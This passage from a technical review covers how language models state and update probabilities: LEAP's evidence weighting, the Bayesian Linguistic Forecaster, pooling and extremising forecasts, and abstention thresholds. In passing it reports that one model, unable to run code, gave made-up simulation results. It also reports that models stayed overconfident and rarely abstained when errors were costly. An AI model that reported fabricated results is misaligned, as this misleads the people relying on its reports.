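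For questions where several options can be true at once, "strong support" means that the item has a probability of 0.85 if the option is true and 0.15 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 5.7, and its logarithm is 1.735. Strong opposition has the inverse ratio, and an irrelevant item has a ratio of 1. The update for each option is

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + η × Σ w × ln(likelihood ratio),

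where w is a weight for the type of evidence and η scales all the evidence up or down. The default for η is 1, and a smaller value would temper the evidence. If only one option can be true, LEAP multiplies each option's prior by its likelihoods, with the same kinds of weights, and divides by the total. For numerical forecasts it combines normal distributions, giving each one a weight of 1 over its variance.

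The researchers chose the numbers in the table themselves instead of fitting them to outcomes. The right ratio for "strong support" could easily be 3 or 10 instead of 5.7. In their tests, halving or doubling η raised ECE only from 0.088 to 0.101 or 0.109, which suggests that calibration depends only modestly on the exact strength.

### Tracing a forecast to its evidence

Because the update is a formula, LEAP can measure an item's contribution by removing it and recalculating the probability. In the merger example, the probability falls from 0.72 to 0.46 without the first article and to 0.56 without the second, so their contributions are 0.26 and 0.16. In one of the paper's cases, the task was to identify a cathedral from a list of clues. The single prompt gave a probability of 0.85 to the wrong cathedral, while LEAP gave 0.54 to the right one. The two largest contributions were +0.249 from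 an item about grave slabs and −0.248 from a search result about the wrong cathedral.

This record also makes mistakes easier to find. Another of the paper's cases is a forecast of Apple's highest share price on January 23, 2026, which turned out to be $249.41. LEAP's prior came from the last seven daily highs and had a mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. The method rejected an analyst's target of $190 because it was eight standard deviations away, and ended with a mean of $250.16 and a standard deviation of $5.70. But one of the two most influential items was the previous day's high, which was already part of the prior. Without that item, the standard deviation would have been $6.40. LEAP checks for overlap between items of evidence, but that check doesn't cover the prior. (The single prompt's forecast was $249.00, which was closer.)

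### Results against a single prompt

Of the benchmark's 347 tasks, 157 are real forecasting questions and the rest are look-up questions, most of them rewritten as multiple choice. Both methods received the same evidence. LEAP was more accurate than the single prompt with all five models tested, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points. Its Brier score was better with three of them and very slightly worse with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

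Chen and colleagues examined calibration on a subset of 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the gain could have come from LEAP's prior or its extra computation, so they also gave these to the single prompt.

| Method | Tokens per task | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 5,733 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt with LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| The same, average of two replies | 11,753 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
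| LEAP without repeated calls | 5,869 | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without a prior | – | 0.281 | 0.213 |

The prior accounts for a little more than a quarter of the improvement in Brier score, and reading the items separately accounts for much of the rest. The simpler version of LEAP uses about as many tokens as the single prompt. The full version asks about each item several times and weakens the evidence when the replies disagree. Averaging probabilities instead of multiplying likelihoods gave a Brier score of 0.239, between those of the single prompt and LEAP. Without a prior, LEAP did worse than the single prompt.

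These are good controls, but 60 tasks are very few for measuring ECE. Also, all the calibration figures come from GPT-5.4-mini, so they can't explain the flat Brier scores of DeepSeek and Gemini, though the paper suggests they do.

The Brier scores should also be compared with the score from splitting the probability evenly across a question's options. The paper averages the squared error over the options, so an even split scores 0.25 with two options and 0.19 with four. Whether LEAP's 0.206 beats an even split depends on the mix of questions, which the paper doesn't give. When Chen and colleagues applied LEAP to evidence collected by four other agent systems, the average Brier score fell from 0.481 to 0.316. That is a large improvement, but 0.316 is still worse than an even split, which scores at most 0.25.

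Explicit updating doesn't always help, and one forecasting system was less accurate with it than without it.

### Documents that share a source

Suppose the second merger article only quotes the first. It then adds nothing, and the right calculation keeps one of them:

(0.30/0.70) × 3 = 1.29,

a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.72. Web searches often return several pages based on the same press release, so this error can be much larger in practice.

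Bayes' rule handles the problem exactly if the second ratio takes the first article into account:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for article 1 × ratio for article 2 given article 1.

If the second article is a copy, the last ratio is 1. If it adds a little new reporting, the ratio might be 1.5, and the probability would be 0.66. LEAP uses a separate call for each article, which makes its evidence easy to trace, but a model that sees one article at a time can't notice overlap or estimate this ratio.

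LEAP addresses this by having the model name the source behind each item, then grouping items with the same source and keeping one from each group. Chen and colleagues compared this grouping with no grouping and with a cruder rule that groups all items from the same website.

| Grouping | Items kept per task | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| By source | 4.37 | 0.206 | 0.088 |
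| By website | 3.72 | 0.214 | 0.080 |

Removing less than one item per task on average nearly halved the calibration error, so a small amount of duplication can make calibration much worse. Grouping by website discards more independent evidence, which may explain its slightly worse Brier score.

Grouping treats two items as either duplicates or fully independent. It also depends on the model identifying a shared source, so two articles that rely on the same unnamed official would probably end up in different groups.

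### Correcting the base rate

Keeping the prior separate also makes it easy to replace. Suppose a model screens job applications and reports a probability of 0.60 that a candidate is qualified, as if half of all applicants were qualified. In fact only 10% are. The correction is

new odds = reported odds × (new prior odds / implicit prior odds),

where the implicit prior is the base rate built into the model's answer. Here the reported odds are 1.5, the new prior odds are 1/9 and the implicit prior odds are 1. The new odds are 0.167, so the probability is 0.14. With an implicit prior of 50%, a report of 0.60 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which is weak evidence against a low base rate.

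The implicit prior is hard to find. If it were 30% instead of 50%, the same report of 0.60 would imply a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and the corrected probability would be 0.28. A user could ask the model for its prior without showing it the application, but the base rate it gives may not be the one that affects its answer. Using labelled examples is safer. A user who has fitted Platt scaling on one population, and knows the base rates of that population and the new one, can add the difference between their log-odds to the shift, b.

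Amin (2026), in *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making*, claims to prove that this kind of correction is impossible without the model's likelihoods. The claim fails when the implicit prior is known. Amin concedes that a user could then recover likelihood ratios, but argues that ratios are insufficient because posterior probabilities must sum to 1. Dividing the unnormalized posteriors by their total makes them sum to 1. The paper's text contains errors, including the sentence "Wait—that doesn't seem right," and its reported savings of $294,000 come from 1,000 synthetic résumés.

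### How good the priors are

When no historical base rate is available, the prior has to come from the model. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross et al., 2025) tested such priors by asking six models for a probability distribution, instead of a single number, for each of 178 statistics about salaries, company finance and health. Most of the statistics described unusual subgroups (for example, the average weight of adults with diabetes who take medication for depression), so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.

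The researchers compared these priors with estimates from small random samples of the real data. They also used Bayes' rule to update both o4-mini's priors and an uninformative prior with the same samples, and compared the results. The table shows how often starting from o4-mini's prior gave the more accurate estimate.

| Data | Prior alone against 5 samples | Prior plus 5 samples | Prior plus 30 samples |
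|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37.0% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Company finance | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Health | 74.3% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

On average, the models' priors were worth only about five samples, but combining the priors with data usually helped. Confidence and accuracy were only weakly related, so a narrow distribution was not a reliable sign of a good estimate.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) describe the OpenEstimate priors as often inaccurate and overconfident. They found severe overconfidence in newer models too when they asked eleven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 population statistics with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models did better, but more reasoning didn't consistently help.

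Even 44% coverage is very low. If the errors are normally distributed around the truth, the intervals are about 3.4 times too narrow. LEAP's numerical update weights each distribution by the inverse of its variance, so a prior that was too narrow by this much would get about eleven times its proper weight relative to new evidence.

The models' central estimates could also be far off. On the health questions about percentages, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Using 18.0% as a prior instead of 40.3% would divide the prior odds by about 3, enough to cancel the evidence from the stronger of the two merger articles.

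Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to find how much wider the intervals need to be. For each of these questions, they divided the size of the model's error by the width of its interval. For each new question, they multiplied the width of the model's interval by roughly the 95th percentile of these ratios to get the margin on either side of the estimate. Coverage rose to nearly 95% in most settings. Like Platt scaling, this needs labelled data from similar questions, and it doesn't improve the central estimates.

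### Whether models update coherently

Using a fixed formula for the update is useful only if the model would do it less accurately on its own. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with an invented world of proteins. The prompt gave the model a prior over eight types of protein, the exact likelihoods of experimental results, and the results so far. The model had to state the posterior, which the researchers could compare with the correct one.

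Without reasoning, all five models tested were far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. With reasoning, the three newer models were almost exactly right, and their errors were mostly in arithmetic. In a harder version, where the likelihoods had no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but, without a way to run code, reported made-up results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

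Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need strict external procedures for updating their beliefs. In a version of Twenty Questions, a model that updated its own beliefs did about as well as one inside such a procedure. But in the protein test the model was given the likelihoods, and judging what a news article implies is a different skill from multiplying given numbers. The result does suggest a stronger baseline for LEAP, in which a single prompt has a reasoning model list a likelihood ratio for each document, allow for shared sources and do the multiplication itself. Chen and colleagues didn't test a baseline of this kind.

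The same study found that asking related questions in separate chats can produce inconsistent probabilities. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, someone who bought a bet on each at those prices would pay 1.10 and get back exactly 1 whatever happened. Filbry and colleagues looked for such guaranteed losses in 30 groups of related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found guaranteed losses in more than half of the groups for almost every combination of model and type of error. When they used a single chat, the rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

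Part of that improvement may be superficial, because the model can simply make its numbers add up within one chat. DINCO uses separate prompts for this reason. LEAP's formula guarantees that its final probabilities are coherent, but separate calls may apply the labels by different standards, so that "strong support" for one document is equivalent to "weak support" for another.

### The order of the evidence

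Bayes' rule gives the same answer regardless of the order of the two articles, since 3 × 2 = 2 × 3. But language models read text in sequence, and reordering the same examples changes the probabilities they assign. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can violate Bayes' rule in this way and still predict almost as well as if it followed the rule.

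They measure the cost with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected increase in log loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. For evidence whose order shouldn't matter, they prove that

average cost of one ordering = cost of the averaged prediction + cost of order sensitivity,

and the last term is never negative. This is the counterpart for log loss of the result that averaging over prompts reduces squared error.

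Suppose the correct probability is 0.72, and the model gives 0.80 with the articles in one order and 0.62 in the other. The two predictions have an average excess log loss of 0.029 bits. Their mean, 0.71, has an excess log loss of 0.0004 bits, so nearly all of the excess loss comes from order sensitivity.

In the main test, the model saw 256 random symbols and predicted the next one. With two possible symbols, the penalty was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. With four, it was 0.039 and 0.022. These penalties are small, but such simple sequences are much easier than a set of conflicting documents. BIRD and LEAP avoid most of the problem because the model never reads the evidence as one sequence.

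### Training a model to update

Developers can train the model to imitate Bayes' rule instead of applying the rule outside the model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer from earlier choices. One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including those that were wrong, and another had learned from the user's true choices.

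The first version matched the Bayesian recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the one-in-three chance level. The spread of the first version's probabilities over the three flights also followed the Bayesian assistant's uncertainty more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30. This is probably because the true choice is always a single flight, even when the evidence so far barely favors it, whereas the assistant's guesses reflect what the evidence supports.

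To see whether the model had learned more than the right outputs, the researchers estimated its beliefs about the user's preferences from its internal state. These estimates were closer to the Bayesian beliefs in the version trained on the assistant's recommendations. Transferring that version's internal beliefs into the other version made its recommendations more Bayesian, but still less so than those of the version trained on the assistant's recommendations.

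This training requires a task where someone can compute the ideal recommendations. That is possible for flights with four numerical features and a short list of possible preferences, but nobody can compute the correct posterior for a set of news articles.

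## Forecasting real events: updating, pooling and recalibration

Researchers can compare a forecast with what later happened even if they don't know the correct posterior. Events that are still open make a strict test, because a model can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't taken place. But measuring calibration takes hundreds of outcomes, which means waiting for many events to resolve.

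Most researchers therefore use backtests. They take events that have already resolved, choose a model whose training data ended before then, and try to restrict its web searches to pages from before the forecast date. This restriction is hard to enforce. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for information about shares in the company Tapestry, with a cutoff date of July 21, 2024. The search service returned the share price from July 2025, which it had taken from a live widget on a web page.

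They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. When they replaced the forecast with 0.5 on every question with at least five suspect results, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. But leaks can have a much larger effect. One open model from OpenAI seemed to be the best forecaster they tested, until they found that 17% of its search queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

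### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Most forecasting agents search the web several times and keep everything they find in one growing prompt. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), introduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), adds a written belief state. The belief state contains a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against the event, and open questions.

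At each step, the model reads the history, rewrites the belief state and chooses its next action. It can search the web, read a page, fetch a data series or submit its forecast. It has at most ten steps. If the question comes from a prediction market, the prompt includes the market price, which serves as the crowd's probability. For other questions, the prompt gives the base rate for that kind of question.

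Each probability becomes the starting point for the next, as in Bayesian updating, but the model writes the new number directly, without explicit likelihoods. Murphy therefore calls the updates "Bayesian-inspired" and not exact.

One of the paper's examples asks whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the probability started at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 0.65 when the model found the president's executive order and a change on Google Maps. It stayed there until the last step, when it dropped to 0.28 because WorldAtlas used static map images that take a long time to update. Murphy attributes the drop to the model connecting facts it had already found. An exact Bayesian update would have counted those facts when they arrived. (WorldAtlas did not make the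 change in time.)

To prevent leaks, Murphy filtered searches by date, used a second model to screen the results, cut off the data tools at the forecast date and blocked sites that might show the outcome. A third model audited the results for one of the two forecast dates. According to this audit, the screening caught 320 of 341 leaks but also discarded 577 harmless results, and 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster still contained information from after the forecast date.

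### Pooling the runs

Different searches can lead to very different forecasts, so Murphy runs BLF five times per question and pools the results. The simplest method is to average the probabilities. As with prompts, the squared error of the average can't exceed the runs' average squared error. The five WorldAtlas forecasts averaged 0.57, which gives a squared error of 0.32, compared with an average of about 0.36 for the individual runs. The run that ended at 0.28 had a squared error of only 0.08, but nobody could have known in advance to choose it.

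Averaging the log-odds instead preserves confident forecasts better. If four runs give 0.95 and one fails and defaults to 0.5, the average probability is 0.86, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.91. It has no guarantee like the one for plain averaging, and in Murphy's tests it gave only a small improvement.

Shrinkage pulls the pooled forecast back towards 0.5 when the runs disagree:

pooled probability = σ(α × average log-odds), with α = max(f, 1 − c × s),

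where s is the standard deviation of the runs' log-odds, and f and c are constants chosen by cross-validation. The idea comes from a Bayesian model in which each run is a noisy measurement of one underlying forecast. If the underlying log-odds vary between questions with variance t, and the runs on one question vary around them with variance v, the right factor for K runs is

α = Kt/(Kt + v).

With five runs and equal variances, α is 0.83, which would turn a pooled forecast of 0.90 into 0.86. The full model can shrink forecasts towards the market price instead of 0.5. On Murphy's data, however, cross-validation gave α = 1, meaning no shrinkage.

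The last step is hierarchical calibration, a version of Platt scaling with a separate shift for each source of questions:

corrected probability = σ(a × z + b + δ),

where z is the pooled log-odds and δ belongs to the source, such as Polymarket. A penalty on large values of δ keeps sources with few questions close to the shared correction.

A plain average of several forecasts is hard to improve on. Alur and colleagues lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 by averaging ten forecasts, and the median did about as well. When they had a language model read the ten forecasts and write a combined one, it scored worse than the average, at 0.1168, apparently because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor agent that ran new searches to settle disagreements, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident, did better than the average, at 0.1125. Murphy had a model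 combine the runs' reasoning without seeing their probabilities, and found that this did worse than the average.

Adding forecasters helps only if they are good enough. *FutureEval spring results* (2026), which covers a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the top two bots together beat the top bot alone. Teams of up to about ten did similarly well, but larger ones did worse.

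### Results on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from prediction platforms, and half are dataset questions, such as whether a share price will have risen by a future date. Murphy tested BLF on questions from two dates in late 2025. The 400 combinations of question and date produced 791 outcomes because most dataset questions cover several future dates.

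The paper reports results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(Brier score)).

A perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50. The overall figure is the average of the indices for market and dataset questions.

| Forecaster | Market | Dataset | Overall | BLF's advantage on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 | – |
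| Market prices and base rates | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 3.4 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.20 (first date only) | 79.5 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 1.4, not significant |
| Foresight-32B (second date only) | 81.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 | 5.6 |

The last column compares forecasters on the same outcomes. This matters because differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores in Murphy's data, and differences between methods for only 2.7%. BLF's advantage over Grok could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

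BLF was the only system to significantly beat the combination of market prices and base rates, but its gain was significant only on dataset questions. On market questions, it was 2.3 points better than the price, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the gain on dataset questions did not come from written beliefs, because BLF bypassed the language model for one of the five data sources and used a simple statistical method. The significance test treats outcomes of the same question on different dates as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the results.

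### What the belief state adds

To isolate the effect of the belief state, Murphy compared BLF with an otherwise similar agent that kept only the history of its searches. Both agents used a plain average of five runs, with no calibration. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Overall index without belief state | Overall change | Change on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.3) | +5.3 |
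| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) | −0.6 |

The belief state helped both Gemini models but not GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why. Writing down a probability at every step may have stopped the Gemini models from moving away from the market price in the prompt without good reason, though Murphy doesn't test this. Without a belief state, all three models scored between 78.9 and 80.4 on market questions, worse than the 81.5 they would have got by copying that price. With it, the two Gemini models scored 84.2 and 83.1, and the spread between their runs fell by about two thirds.

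The written summary also seems to preserve most of the information the model needs. In a smaller test, Murphy deleted the older history at each step and kept only the latest belief state and search result. The index was 2.4 points higher than with the full history, a difference that chance could explain.

### Replacing the written update with Bayes' rule

Murphy also tested whether explicit likelihoods would do better. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and in a separate call how typical they would be if it were not. The update was

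posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + λ × Σ ln((r₁ + 0.5)/(r₀ + 0.5)),

where r₁ and r₀ are the two ratings and λ tempers the evidence. Ratings of 8 and 3 give a likelihood ratio of 2.43. Starting from even odds, the probability would rise to 0.71 with λ = 1, but only to 0.58 with λ = 0.35.

Each search depends on what earlier searches found, so the correct likelihood also depends on that earlier evidence, as with the second of the two merger articles. Murphy therefore tried several versions that gave the model different amounts of earlier evidence. All of them used the searches that BLF had made on 80 questions.

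| Update | Brier Index | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (market price or 0.5) | 63.1 | 0.117 |
| Ratings of the raw search text | 63.1 | 0.114 |
| The same, given the previous belief summary | 64.9 | 0.097 |
| Ratings of short summaries, given the belief summary and earlier evidence | 65.7 | 0.103 |
| BLF's written update | 70.4 | 0.083 |

The explicit updates did much worse, even though Murphy chose the best λ for each version using the test questions. For the raw text, the best λ was 0.05, so the ratings were almost useless. The comparison somewhat favors BLF, because BLF chose the searches to suit its own reasoning and its headline results came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that gave the ratings.

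### Why LEAP's results differ

In Chen and colleagues' tests, explicit updating with LEAP was more accurate than a single prompt. Several differences in design could explain why Murphy found the opposite.

| | LEAP | Murphy's explicit update |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative it was compared with | One prompt with all the evidence | An agent that revised its belief after every search |
| Evidence judged in each call | One item | Everything returned by one search step |
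| Judgement requested | How strongly the item supports each answer | How typical the text would be under one outcome |
| Overlapping evidence | Keeps one item per source | Shows the model earlier evidence, and tempers |
| Prior | Past data, the model's estimate or a neutral value | Market price or 0.5 |
| Questions | 347, of which 157 are forecasts | 80, all forecasts |

The most important difference is probably what each method was compared against. LEAP beat a model that had to weigh all the evidence in one pass, whereas Murphy's explicit update lost to a model that could reconsider its view up to ten times. Both results could hold on the same questions if LEAP did better than the single prompt but worse than BLF.

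What the model is asked to judge may matter too. An article about a planned merger would look fairly typical whether or not the merger went ahead, so the two ratings could be almost the same even if one sentence in the article were strong evidence. LEAP asks directly about support, which draws attention to that sentence. But when Murphy asked directly for the log of the likelihood ratio, the answers were too large and often had the wrong sign. LEAP's fixed table of labels prevents answers that are too large, but it doesn't prevent wrong signs.

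The mix of questions is a weaker explanation. On Chen and colleagues' 60-task subset, LEAP's advantage grew as the forecast horizon lengthened from 7 to 60 days, which counts against the idea that explicit updating suits look-up questions, where one document can settle the answer. Neither paper tests BLF, LEAP and a single prompt on the same questions and evidence, which would resolve much of this.

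### Extremising

Alur and colleagues' system, the AIA Forecaster, pools ten independent forecasts, lets the supervisor agent revise the result, and then moves it away from 0.5. Forecasters call this last step extremising. For n forecasts, the usual formula is

pooled log-odds = d × average log-odds,

with d greater than 1. Alur and colleagues show that this is Platt scaling with slope d and no shift, applied to the average log-odds. Shrinkage uses the same formula with a factor below 1. Murphy's shrinkage rule never allows a factor above 1, so its choice of α = 1 doesn't rule out a benefit from extremising.

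Extremising can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each finds a different, independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 3. Both forecast 0.75, so their average is also 0.75. But the two clues together give odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90, which corresponds to d = 2. If both forecasters had found the same clue, 0.75 would be right and d should be 1. With a prior of 50%, d therefore serves as the effective number of independent forecasts, which also set the strength of tempering for repeated samples.

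Alur and colleagues used d = √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work. This changes a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and one of 0.85 to 0.95. They compared several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None, average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Average log-odds, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling of the average probability, slope √3 | 0.1076 |
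| Platt scaling, fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to another benchmark | 0.1104 |

The fixed value did better than a correction fitted to another benchmark, and almost as well as one fitted to other questions from the same benchmark. Alur and colleagues call Platt scaling essential and blame the underconfidence on training with human feedback, which they think teaches models to hedge. In one of their examples, a model estimated a 98% chance that a swimming record would stand, then lowered it to 97% to allow for unknowns. But training can't be the whole explanation, because the median forecast of human superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was also underconfident. Its best slope was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Pooling probably accounts for part of the underconfidence.

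Murphy found no statistically clear gain from Platt scaling or hierarchical calibration with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5 showed small gains, which were larger when the prompt left out the market price (for hierarchical calibration, 1.8 points of Brier Index without the price and 1.0 with it). When a forecast already follows a well-calibrated price, there is little to correct. Market questions also make up half of Murphy's overall score but only 76 of Alur and colleagues' 498 questions, and the two systems used different models, so their results don't conflict. They suggest checking whether a new system is underconfident before extremising its forecasts.

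### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Single forecasts from a language model often need the opposite correction. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that stated forecasts were overconfident, so multiplying their log-odds by √3 would make them worse. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a one-billion-parameter language model that reads the question and another model's forecast and returns a Beta distribution over the event's probability. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the variance measures its uncertainty.

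The calibrator can't learn the variance from outcomes alone. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20), for example, both have a mean of 0.6, so a single yes or no is equally likely under either, even though the second is much narrower. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, this is the disagreement between forecasters. Polymarket provides only prices, so they used the variation in price over time, which is rather different from disagreement. The calibrator combines five Beta distributions so that it can represent divided opinion.

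They trained it on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 onwards. These are the results for forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4.

| Method | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.732 | 0.036 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |

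Platt scaling, which has only two parameters, achieved most of the same improvement in Brier score. The version tested applies the scaling to the probability instead of the log-odds, so the standard version might do slightly better or worse. The calibrator's particular advantage is discrimination, because it takes the question as input and can therefore change the order of the forecasts, which Platt scaling can't do.

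With weaker models, the calibrator may be mostly making its own forecast. It lowered Qwen3-8B's Brier score from 0.185 to 0.137, but a version given only the question, without the initial forecast, scored 0.140. That version had presumably learned which kinds of question usually resolve to "yes", information similar to the base rates in Murphy's prompts.

This knowledge transferred better than a fixed correction. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, Platt scaling raised the ECE of Qwen3-32B's forecasts from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. The Brier scores were 0.238 for the stated forecasts, 0.251 with Platt scaling and 0.228 with the calibrator. Always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25, so even the best of these forecasts were not very informative. The calibrator's variance also predicted the size of the forecasting error better than the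 models' stated confidence did.

### ForecastBench in mid-2026

The standings have changed since Murphy's comparison. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a newer system from Cassi ranked first among AI systems. The test could not distinguish the accuracy of this system, or of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected overall parity for November 2026.

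The evidence for parity is indirect. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the human and AI forecasts are for different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove there isn't one. On Metaculus, professional forecasters still beat the bots in the spring of 2026.

Market prices complicate the comparison further, because systems can use them as inputs. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but Dominus (2026) supports the concern in *The Copier Line*. By August 11, 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to assess, 442 scored worse than the price they were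 given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

A forecast can add information to a market price even if it is no more accurate than the price. Alur and colleagues backtested this on 1,610 forecasts for heavily traded markets, where the price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126. The best weighted average gave the price a weight of 0.67 and the AIA Forecaster 0.33, and it scored 0.106. They also made forecasts for markets that were still open. On the 64 that soon closed, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 and the price 0.111, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

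## Turning a probability into a decision

A 75% chance of being right is good enough for a quiz answer but far too low for a drug dose, so a user deciding whether to act on an answer also needs to know how serious a mistake would be.

### The answer-or-abstain threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it earns on average

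p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

This is greater than 0 only if

p > L/(1 + L).

With L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with L = 9 it is 0.9.

The rule only works if p is the true probability. With L = 9, a model that assigns its answers a probability of 0.95 but is right 75% of the time will answer and lose an average of 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 = 1.5 points per question, while abstaining would lose none.

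Overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between the stated and the true probability. This model states 0.95 when the true probability is 0.75, so its overconfidence matters only for penalties L between 3 and 19. With L = 2 the threshold is 0.67, so the model should answer at either probability, and correcting its confidence would not change the decision.

Discrimination also matters. In the running example, 60 answers were right 75% of the time and 40 were right 60% of the time. With L = 2, a user with calibrated confidences gives only the first 60 answers and scores 45 − 2 × 15 = 15 points. A user who has only the overall rate of 0.69 gives all 100 and scores 69 − 2 × 31 = 7 points.

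### Whether models follow the rule

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply this rule themselves. They told ten models the scoring rule, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and let them either answer with a stated confidence or abstain. Most of the models were smaller or cheaper ones from 2025, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set covering many disciplines.

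The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty made abstaining the best choice for most questions. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. Telling them to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold to the stated confidences outside the model. The results are for Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, and scores are divided by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable.

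| Model | Average confidence | Score, model's own decisions | Score, threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.761 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.935 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The threshold improved every model's score, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the confidences are useful. But none of the ten models reached 0, the score for always abstaining. On these questions, the gain came from answering less often, not from picking the right questions to answer. The results on GPQA Diamond better support their view. Averaged over all penalties, the threshold again improved every score, and nine of the ten models finished above 0.

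Other evidence suggests that models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four answer options, then asked them again with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that urged caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence, measured beforehand from its token probabilities, predicted when it would abstain, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

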